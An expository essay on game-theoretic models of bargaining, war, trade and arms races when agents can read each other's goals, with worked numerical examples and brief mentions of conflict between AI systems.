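# Bargaining, Deterrence and Arming When Agents Can Read Each Other's Goals

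## What it means to read an agent's goals

Two sides in a dispute often fight even though both would do better to settle. Two states go to war over territory they could have divided. A firm and its supplier spend years in court and then agree on a sum both would have accepted at the start. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations. A central one is that each side knows its own goals but can only guess at the other's, so it may ask for too much, dismiss a sincere offer as a trick, or arm against a neighbour with no hostile intentions.

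Suppose that agents could read one another's goals. Each could verify what the other wants, including how much it would give up to avoid a fight. The agents might be states, firms, people or computer programs. Theorists disagree about how much conflict would remain, partly because "reading" can mean several different things.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, knowing an agent's goals means knowing its payoffs. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It covers everything the player cares about, so a state that minds civilian deaths on the other side gets a lower payoff from a bloody victory.

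A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for anyone. Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, gave trade wars and excessive pollution as cases where individually rational choices add up to collective irrationality.

Two agents can know each other's payoffs exactly and still end up with a worse result for both than they could have had. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer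 mutual cooperation.

### The bargaining range

War seems to differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma because the two sides can talk and strike a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when they know beforehand that fighting is costly. His model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory. A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs A cA and costs B cB, in the same units as the prize.

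A risk-neutral state prefers any settlement that gives it more than it expects from war. A expects p − cA from war, so it prefers any x larger than that. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it prefers any settlement in which its share, 1 − x, is larger than that, which means x is smaller than p + cB. Both states therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has width cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

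In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and neither should accept less than that. Settling saves the $40 that a fight would cost them in total, so in whole dollars every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

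A better chance of winning shifts the range, while a lower cost of war narrows it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so the range for A's share moves up to between $60 and $100 but is still $40 wide. If instead the odds stay even and war costs A only $5, war is worth $45 to A, and the range narrows to between $45 and $70.

Fearon defines the cost terms relative to what a state stands to gain, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cA even if it expects to lose few soldiers. A state with a low cA is willing to bear a lot for the stakes, and writers on conflict call this willingness resolve. For bargaining, cA is the most important thing to learn about a state's goals.

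Fearon defends the three assumptions behind this result. First, there must be one true probability that A would win. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both, but rational leaders should realise that they cannot both be right. Second, the states must not enjoy gambling for all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have, though Hitler may be an exception. Third, the prize must be divisible. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, but Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. He concedes that nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was in the age of princes, but he attributes this to domestic politics rather than to any change in how divisible the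 land is.

If the range nearly always exists, explaining war means showing what keeps the two sides from finding a deal inside it or keeping to one. Fearon gives two main explanations: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal.

### Types and private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own goals, costs or strength and the other side does not. For a long time game theory had no good way to handle it. Harsanyi (1967) explained why in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, using the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since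 that belief will affect firm 2's price, and so on without end.

Harsanyi's solution was to treat each player as if chance had drawn it from a population of possible players. A player's type is everything it privately knows about itself that affects its payoffs, and for Harsanyi this includes its beliefs about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but both know the probabilities with which chance draws the types, and this shared knowledge stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

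In the $100 example, suppose that war costs A either $20 or $5 and only A knows which. A has two possible types, and its strategy has to cover both. For example, A might settle for anything above $30 if its cost is $20 and hold out for more than $45 if its cost is $5. B, whose cost everyone knows, picks the strategy that does best on average, given the probability of each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define it in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, every type of every player makes a best response given the probabilities of the other players' types.

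Under complete information, all players know one another's goals and options, but they don't necessarily know what the others will do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road each know that the other wants to get past without a collision, but they may still swerve to the same side of the road.

### What an agent might read

The most obvious things to read are an agent's present goals, which means learning both what the agent wants and how much it would risk to get it. Harsanyi pointed out that players may know that a rival prefers more money to less without knowing how much risk it would run to get more. A state that learns only that its neighbour wants a province still knows almost nothing about where the bargaining range lies.

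Knowing an agent's goals is different from knowing its strength. Two states could know exactly what each other wants and still disagree about who would win a war. Learning about an agent's goals or strength can also reveal other information that the agent would rather keep private. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, a country has an army that may be weak or strong and a vulnerable point whose location its rival does not know. Inspectors who assess the army will also find the vulnerable point.

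An agent's plans are what it intends to do. Its goals often don't determine its plans, because a game can have several equilibria, as with the two drivers. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a small game in which player A moves first and judges each move by the worst payoff that could follow from it. If player B stays silent, A avoids the left-hand branch and B gets a payoff of 2. If B truthfully reveals its plan for that branch, meaning which option it would pick there, A goes left and B gets 3.

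A decision procedure goes further than a plan because it determines how an agent will choose in each circumstance, and the circumstances may include the other side's procedure. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, note that game theory traditionally treats players as opaque, meaning that if one player changes its strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. That assumption fails once agents can read each other's procedures. If an agent rewrites its procedure to cheat, the other side may see the change and respond. Computer programs that read each other's source code are the clearest case, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend the idea to company bylaws and government constitutions.

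Harsanyi distinguished knowing an agent's history, the record of what it has done, from having complete information. Players have perfect information if they know all the earlier moves, but they may still know little about one another's payoffs. For example, a state that has kept ten treaties may be honest, or it may have found each one profitable.

Future goals are the hardest to read because they may not exist yet. An exact reading of what an agent wants today does not settle what it will want in ten years, or what its successor will want after an election or a change of owner. An agent's conduct can also change while its goals stay the same. For example, a state may accept half of a disputed territory while it is weak and demand more once it is strong.

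### Who reads whom, and how well

One agent may be able to read the other without being read itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers settings in which one party, the principal, sets the terms for another, the agent, who has private information. A principal who learns this information will set terms that leave the agent barely better off than if it had refused. In the $100 example, if B knows that fighting is worth exactly $30 to A and B can make a single final offer, B can offer $31 and keep $69. If A could also read B, it would know how much B stands to lose from a fight, but how much that helps A depends on whether A can make offers too.

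It also matters whether an agent knows that others are reading it. Harsanyi's regress applies here. A state that has secretly learned its rival's resolve is in a different position from one whose rival knows about the discovery.

Readings vary in accuracy too. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each player's program a belief that assigns probabilities to the programs the other player might have submitted. The belief can range from certainty about the program the other player actually submitted to one that is the same whatever the other player submitted, and so carries no information. They set the accuracy separately for each player, so the same framework covers one-sided and mutual reading. *Translucent Players* (2016) has a simpler version, in which a player believes that the other side would detect a change of strategy with some probability. Errors about goals can matter just as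 much. Someone who reads A's cost of war as $20 when it is $5 will think that A would settle for a little over $30, when A will refuse anything below $45.

### Four views

The most optimistic view is that readable goals would prevent most conflict. If both sides can see where the bargaining range lies, neither has reason to bluff or to test the other by fighting, and a peaceful state can stop arming against a neighbour it can see is peaceful. This view assumes that each side can read the other's present goals fairly exactly. If they disagree about who would win, they must also be able to read each other's strength, and if they arm because a neighbour's goals may change, they need some ability to read its future goals.

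Others hold that promises would stay unreliable even if each side could read the other's present goals and strength exactly, because either side may later want to break a deal that both prefer today, and both can see this.

A more recent line of work starts from agents' decision procedures. If each agent can verify how the other will choose, each can write a promise into its own procedure. In a program equilibrium, for example, no player gains by submitting a different program. Both agents must be able to read each other's procedures, and in the simplest versions they read them exactly.

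The last view is that being read weakens deterrence, which works by threatening an opponent with harm. Some threats succeed only because the opponent cannot tell whether the threatener would carry them out. An opponent that can read the threatener's present goals can detect these bluffs, even if the threatener cannot read the opponent's goals. The side whose bluff is exposed may be the one whose threats were keeping the peace.

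These views are not all rivals. Fearon's two mechanisms supply the starting point for both the first and the second, and someone could accept all four for different disputes. They part on five questions:

- Would agents agree to be read? An agent with a bluff to protect, or a vulnerable point to hide, has reasons to refuse even if everyone would gain from general openness.
- Would agents change their goals because others can read them? In the $100 example, A's minimum rises from $30 to $45 if its cost of war falls from $20 to $5. A side that could make itself mind war less, and could show it, might get a better deal.
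- How accurate must the reading be? Some arrangements may survive frequent errors and others may collapse after one.
- Which settlement would agents choose when several are possible? There are 39 whole-dollar splits between $31/$69 and $69/$31, and knowing that all of them beat fighting does not pick one out. If both sides irrevocably commit themselves to taking $60, they will fight with everything in the open.
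- How much conflict comes from hidden information in the first place? If most wars and failed bargains have other causes, reading goals would leave most of them in place.

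## The view that readable goals would prevent failed bargains

Fearon thinks a war is only partly explained by saying that one government misjudged how hard another would fight. He lists several common explanations of this kind: Germany misjudged Russia and Britain in 1914, Japan misjudged the United States in 1941, and the United States misjudged China in Korea. If a wrong guess can lead to a ruinous war, both sides have good reason to correct it beforehand, and they can talk to each other. Fearon therefore wants to know why German leaders didn't simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

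So ignorance does not explain war on its own. Something must also keep the two sides from sharing what they know, and Fearon proposes that it is each side's wish for a larger share. Both sides have a reason to be honest about their resolve, since they want to avoid a war, but exaggerating it might win them a better settlement. The argument for readable goals is that a side gains nothing by exaggerating its resolve if the other side can check it.

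### Bargaining with an opponent of unknown resolve

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.5. War would lower A's payoff by 0.2 whether it won or lost, so A expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting. War would lower B's payoff by 0.3 if B is weak and by 0.05 if B is strong. "Weak" and "strong" refer to B's resolve, since both types are equally likely to win. A weak B expects 0.2 from war and a strong B expects 0.45, and each will accept any offer at least that good. Only B knows its type. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

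A should offer either 0.2 or 0.45, because anything in between gives a weak B more than it needs and still leads a strong B to fight. If A offers 0.45, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.55. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights and A expects only 0.3.

If 60 percent of Bs are weak, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 to A on average. That is more than the 0.55 from the high offer, so A makes the low offer and war follows 40 percent of the time. A knowingly accepts this risk for the chance of a bigger share. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, since a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

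If only 40 percent of Bs are weak, the low offer is worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, so A makes the high offer and there is no war, even though A still can't tell which type it faces. A makes the low offer only if more than half of Bs are weak. Even with 60 percent weak, A would make the high offer if war cost it more than 0.325. Fearon proves a more general result for a B whose cost of war can be any amount above zero. Under mild assumptions, if A's own cost is low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

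Models with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer may exaggerate the danger that private information leads to war. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, models a longer exchange of offers. In that model, the two sides can reach a peaceful agreement despite private information if the dissatisfied state is not too impatient.

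### Why talking doesn't help

Suppose B can speak before A makes its offer. A strong B wants A to know it is strong, because a low offer would lead to war. But if A gave 0.45 to every B that claimed to be strong, weak Bs would make the same claim, leaving A with 0.55 from every B. Since 60 percent of Bs are weak, A does better to ignore the claim and offer 0.2.

Fearon proves that this holds for any announcement that does not itself change either side's payoffs. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as it would have been without any talk.

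He finds the same pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, feared that Germany would look like the aggressor if he revealed how firmly it backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with a British plan for a conference. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

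Talk can work better when the hidden information is about something other than resolve. In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, one state is unsure which policy the other prefers, rather than how much the other would suffer in a war. Talk alone can then bring peace, presumably because a state gains less by lying about what it wants than by lying about how hard it would fight. If so, verification matters most for the part of an agent's goals that determines the least it would accept.

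### Signals that risk war

B can make its claim more believable by doing something that a weak B would not do. Fearon mentions five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. But the signals that best separate strong states from weak ones are often those that could start a war, because a strong state has less to fear from war.

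For example, suppose B now gets 0.4 if it stays quiet and 0.5 if it mobilises its army, but mobilising sets off a war with probability r. Mobilising is then worth 0.5 − 0.3r to a weak B and 0.5 − 0.05r to a strong one. A weak B stays quiet only if r is above one third. A strong B mobilises even at much higher risks, because its alternative is a war worth 0.45 to it. So A can infer from mobilisation that B is strong only if mobilising carries more than a one-in-three chance of war.

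Spending money wouldn't work in this case. An expense would have to exceed 0.1 to deter a weak B, but a strong B would spend at most 0.05, because it can get 0.45 by fighting.

States sometimes go to war to send a signal. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought much larger opponents, in wars they were likely to lose, partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. He also suggests that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. If others could verify how strong a state is and how hard it would be to subdue, it would not need to fight to prove either.

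### What changes when A can read B

In the original example, if A can read B's cost of war before making its offer, A offers 0.2 to a weak B and 0.45 to a strong one, and both accept.

| Share of Bs that are weak | Can A read B? | A's average payoff | Weak B gets | Strong B gets | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45, by fighting | 40% |
| 60% | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45, by agreement | 0% |
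| 40% | No | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45, by agreement | 0% |
| 40% | Yes | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45, by agreement | 0% |

When 60 percent of Bs are weak, reading prevents the wars. Without reading, there was a 40 percent chance of a war that would have cost the two sides a combined 0.25, so reading saves 0.10 on average. A gets the whole saving because A makes the only offer.

When 40 percent of Bs are weak, there would be no war even without reading. Reading only lets A identify the Bs that would settle for less, so each weak B loses 0.25 to A. Whether reading prevents a war or only shifts the division depends on what A would have done without it. A weak B has reason to object when reading only shifts the division.

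This example is favourable to reading in one respect, because it hides only B's cost of war. Even without reading, A could guarantee peace by offering B half, which any B with an even chance of winning and some cost of war would prefer to fighting. If B's strength is also hidden, A no longer knows which division matches the odds. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold however the two sides bargain, and found that uncertainty about costs may be relatively benign, while uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. When strength is uncertain, under fairly weak conditions, no form of bargaining with voluntary agreements can rule out war.

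Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 after disagreeing about strength in this way. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own largely untested army. Fearon argues that Japan could not have shared this information because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

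If Russia had been able to read Japan's goals, it would have learned that Japan was willing to fight, but not that Japan had a good chance of winning. Reading Japan's military plans as well would have changed Japan's actual chance of winning. However, Fearon notes that leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve, while he knows of no clear case in which they took an opponent's firmness as evidence of its military strength. If he is right, resolve may be more important to read in practice, even though hidden strength is the harder problem in theory.

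### Hidden values in trade

The argument also applies outside war. In a 2025 essay for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, Lake and Wan trace the bargaining view of war to the economist Ronald Coase. His conditions for efficient bargaining include perfect information, and economists have since worked out what happens to ordinary trade without it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but can only assign probabilities to what it is worth to the other. An ideal way of bargaining would meet four conditions:

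- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.
- Each side does best to report its value honestly, if the other does the same.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure meets all four conditions if the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible. Their result also covers ordinary haggling, even though nobody reports a value in it. An intermediary could ask each side privately for its value and then haggle for both exactly as they would have done themselves. Anyone who could gain by lying to this intermediary could also have gained by haggling differently. Any result that haggling can produce in equilibrium can therefore also be reached through honest reports, which economists call the revelation principle.

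Suppose that a buyer and a seller each place a value on an object, and that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more half the time, by an average of 1/3, so carrying out every worthwhile trade would yield an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with what bargainers can actually get. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the average gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of the full gains. Fixing the price at 1/2 and letting each side accept or refuse yields 1/8, or 75 percent.

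A simple game achieves the 9/64. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. For example, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only 16 percent of the total possible gains.

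An outside subsidy can make honesty possible. Suppose the buyer pays what the seller says the object is worth, and the seller receives what the buyer says it is worth. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and an outsider has to cover the difference. This subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

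If both sides can verify each other's values, the honesty condition is no longer needed, because neither can deceive the other about its value. The other three conditions are then easy to meet. For example, the two sides can trade at the midpoint between their values whenever the buyer's is higher. Neither loses, no outsider pays, and together they gain the full 1/6. Verifying only the seller's value would be enough if the price always equaled it, although the seller would then gain nothing from the sale.

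Hidden values don't always prevent efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens without anyone having to verify the other's value. As in the case where 40 percent of Bs are weak, one set of terms is acceptable to everyone who should make a deal.

### Agreeing on who would win

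Some writers on advanced AI go further and claim that agents that share knowledge of who would win a war never need to fight one. Two AI systems that could inspect each other, or run a simulation that both trusted, would agree on each side's odds of winning. They could then divide the stakes based on those odds and avoid the losses of fighting. This would matter a good deal if it were right. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk, and thinks that aligning the systems (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) does not do enough to remove it.

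As stated, the claim leaves out resolve. It has to cover the costs of war as well as the odds of winning. In the example, A and B always agreed that A had an even chance of winning, but they still went to war 40 percent of the time because A didn't know what war would cost B. Fearon makes the same point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who thought wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

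The view also leaves out commitment. Suppose A and B know everything about each other and agree to toss a coin for the whole prize instead of fighting. Whichever side loses the toss has nothing, and a war is still worth 0.3 to it, so it will fight anyway. An equal split avoids this problem because each side would rather keep 0.5 than fight, but a change in the odds of winning a war could make one side prefer to fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raises this worry about AI systems whose capabilities keep growing, because they may be unable to credibly promise to keep today's bargain.

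Powell objects on historical grounds to treating information as the main obstacle. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its opponent would settle for always prefers to concede it, however much that is, because it would lose more by fighting. He argues that this does not fit Britain in 1939. Uncertainty about Hitler's ambitions helps explain the concessions Britain and France made in the 1930s, but Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

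## The view that readable goals would end arming out of fear

In the bargaining examples, A and B wanted the same prize, and B had reason to seem tougher than it was. Two states that want nothing from each other can also come into conflict, because neither can be sure of the other's goals. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that each then has reason to seem as peaceful as possible.

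A state that builds tanks to defend itself can usually attack with them too. Its neighbour feels less safe and may build tanks in response, which makes the first state feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1970s. Arming for this reason is a form of hedging, which means insuring against the chance that another state is or will become hostile. States also hedge by seeking allies or holding back cooperation.

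Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the arms race between India and Pakistan as possible examples. They quote a 1999 report that Indians often said Pakistan understood India had no hostile designs on it, while many Pakistanis feared that their country might not survive a major Indian attack. If India really had no such designs and Pakistan could have verified this, Pakistan would have had less reason to arm.

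### How fear spreads

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Suppose a state loses 1 if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.05 if it arms alone. Each state's cost of arming, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9, and each state knows only its own c.

| | Rival arms | Rival stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −c | 0.05 − c |
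| Stay unarmed | −1 | 0 |

The cost c covers more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low c, and one who would rather spend the money on fighting poverty has a high c. So a state that could read its rival's goals would learn the rival's c.

About 6 percent of states (0.05/0.9) have a cost below 0.05 and arm whatever their rival does. The others would most like both sides to stay unarmed, but would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival. If two of these other states knew each other's costs, they would be in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will hunt a hare alone if he expects the other to do the same. Both states staying unarmed would be an equilibrium, and so would both arming.

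When costs are private, a state has to allow for the chance p that its rival will arm. Arming is better than staying unarmed if the state's cost c is below 0.05 + 0.95p. At least 6 percent of rivals are sure to arm, so every state with a cost below about 0.10 should arm too, which raises the share that arms to 11 percent. Every state with a cost below 0.16 should then arm, which raises the share to 18 percent. The next steps bring it to 24, 31 and 38 percent, and by the twelfth step after the original 6 percent, everyone arms.

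Each state can reason through all these steps before it decides, without any time passing between them. If both do so, they both arm, and this is the only equilibrium. The average state pays 0.45 for weapons that give it no advantage, although 94 percent of states would have stayed unarmed if they had been sure that their rivals would too.

Baliga and Sjöström credit this reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

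### When everyone arms

Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for the fear to make every state arm. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost of arming is at most c, and let d be the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. Every state arms, however small the gain from arming alone, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. This means that at every cost level, the risk from rivals with lower costs is large enough to justify arming. In the example, d is 1 and F(c) is c/0.9, which is always at least c. Even if the gain from arming alone were 0.0001, so that only one state in 9,000 would arm whatever it expected its rival to do, every state would still arm.

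The condition fails if enough states find arming very costly. *The Hobbesian Trap*, a later chapter by Baliga and Sjöström (2011), allows for states that would stay unarmed even against an armed rival. If costs in the example ran from 0 to 1.5 instead of 0 to 0.9, about 3 percent of states would always arm, and the process would stop once 9 percent of all states had armed.

For the fear to spread, there must also be states with a range of intermediate arming costs. Suppose 6 percent of states always arm and all the rest have an arming cost of 0.5. With a 6 percent risk, arming is worthwhile only for states with a cost below 0.10, so the rest can stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström mention an earlier model by Andrew Kydd with only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking, in which security-seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. It is hard to say which model better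 describes real governments, because that depends on how much their attitudes to weapons differ and how much their rivals know about those differences.

Both models assume that when one side arms, the other becomes more inclined to arm. Game theorists call such choices strategic complements. If aggression instead makes the other side more likely to back down, uncertainty can restrain aggression.

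### What reading and talk can each achieve

Now suppose each state can read the other's cost before it decides. In about 89 percent of pairs (0.944 × 0.944), neither state is the kind that always arms, so both can stay unarmed. In the other 11 percent, at least one always arms, and the other sees this and arms too. If the pairs that can stay unarmed do so, the average loss falls from 0.45 to about 0.03. No state does worse than when everyone armed.

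However, the peaceful pairs are still in a stag hunt, and if each expects the other to arm, both will. Jervis thought states arm in a stag hunt partly because they don't understand the situation. Baliga and Sjöström agree that rational states with known goals should manage to stay unarmed, perhaps after talking. They also cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that talk is especially unreliable in a stag hunt, because even a state that plans to arm wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it would promise peace too.

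Being able to read one state's cost is enough to stop the fear from spreading through all the types. Suppose both states know B's cost, but only A knows A's. B faces a 6 percent risk that A is a type that always arms, so B can stay unarmed if its own cost is above 0.10. A can see this, so it stays unarmed too unless it is a type that always arms. Neither state arms in about 84 percent of pairs. B bears the remaining risk, since it is unarmed against an armed A in 5 percent of pairs.

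States that can't read each other might try to talk first. By Aumann's reasoning, they would all promise peace and nobody would believe them. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk does help, because some states care more than others about knowing what their rival will do. Each state announces "Hawk" or "Dove", and the states fall into three groups:

- Very tough states have the lowest costs. They say "Dove" and then arm, hoping to catch a peaceful rival unarmed.
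- Fairly tough states have somewhat higher costs and mainly want to do the same as their rival. They say "Hawk".
- Normal states have the highest costs. They say "Dove" and stay unarmed if their rival says it too.

If both states say "Hawk", neither arms, because each now knows the other is not the kind that always arms. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", normal states risk staying unarmed because the fairly tough states have identified themselves, which leaves a gap in the range of types through which fear would otherwise spread.

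A fairly tough state gains from saying "Hawk" because it then knows what its rival will do. With the numbers above, a state with a cost of 0.3 loses 0.26 on average if it says "Hawk". It loses 0.27 if it says "Dove" and then arms, and 0.30 if it says "Dove" and trusts other doves. A normal state with a cost of 0.6 would lose 0.52 by saying "Hawk" but only 0.34 by saying "Dove" and meaning it.

In this example, about 26 percent of states are very tough, 13 percent are fairly tough and 61 percent are normal. The table compares the results of talking and reading, assuming that states stay unarmed whenever the equilibrium allows it.

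| | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk or reading | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Talk | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Both know B's cost | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Both know both costs | 89% | 0% | 11% |

Another talk equilibrium of the same game leaves 44 percent of pairs unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can make arming as rare as one likes, but only if states that always arm are rare enough. When the gain from arming alone is 0.0001, talk leaves about 93 percent of pairs unarmed. When the gain is 0.05, reading does much better than talk, mainly because it exposes very tough states that pretend to be doves.

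They compare these pretended doves to Hitler, who in 1935 signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and did not intend to keep it. The British knew that his true strength was hard to assess but thought he was worth trusting. In 1940 Goebbels boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was well armed. If Britain could have read those goals in 1935, the accord would not have reassured it. Readable goals therefore hurt states that benefit from false reassurance, although they leave no state worse off than an arms race that includes everyone would.

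### Reassurance and what it costs

A state can also show that it is peaceful by doing something a hostile state would not. A common example is Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet troops from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

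For example, suppose a state can disband part of its army before its neighbour decides whether to arm. The neighbour's trust is worth 0.3 to a peaceful state and 0.4 to a greedy one, which plans to exploit it later. A peaceful state would lose 0.5 by disbanding its whole army, because it would be exposed to attack. A greedy state would lose 1, because it would also have to give up its conquests. Smaller cuts bring proportionately smaller losses.

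A greedy state would disband at most 40 percent of its army to win the neighbour's trust, and a peaceful state would disband up to 60 percent. A cut of slightly more than 40 percent would therefore convince the neighbour that the state is peaceful, but a peaceful state loses about 0.2 by making it. If the neighbour could verify the state's goals, the peaceful state could keep its army and avoid this loss. It would gain more from verification where no cut would be convincing. For example, if the neighbour's trust were worth 0.7 to a greedy state, the greedy state would disband up to 70 percent of its army, and a peaceful state would not be willing to make a cut large enough to prove its goals.

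Yoder argues that honest states often have to give up more to prove that they are peaceful than to prove that they are resolved. A leader who publicly threatens to fight, and means it, loses nothing by making the threat, because they won't back down and be embarrassed. Most ways of showing peaceful intentions leave even a well-meaning state worse off. A state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries. An arms control treaty is convincing only if it favours the other side, since a greedy state would also sign one that favoured itself. Public promises of restraint don't solve the problem either, because voters seem less inclined to punish a leader who breaks one than a leader who backs down from a threat.

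Even honest behaviour can be hard to interpret. In the late 19th century, Britain kept its markets open while the United States, a rising power, protected its own. Yoder notes that Britain had trouble telling whether the Americans opposed an open world economy or were taking advantage of British openness while it lasted. If the British could have read American goals, they would not have had to guess.

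Scholars disagree about how often peaceful states can find a signal that works. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, think that states have to assume the worst about each other. Others think that a peaceful state can always find a signal costly enough to convince its rival but not too risky to send. If this second group is right, reading goals would mainly save states the cost of signalling. Reading goals could prevent many more conflicts if the realists are right and states mostly fear what their rivals want at present.

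The working paper *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models reassurance between groups that meet repeatedly. In the model, each generation remembers only whether the other group seemed to attack last time, and this memory may be wrong. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that a costly private message makes conflict between two peaceful groups less likely to start. If such messages sometimes leak, a public success can lead to permanent peace and a public failure to permanent conflict.

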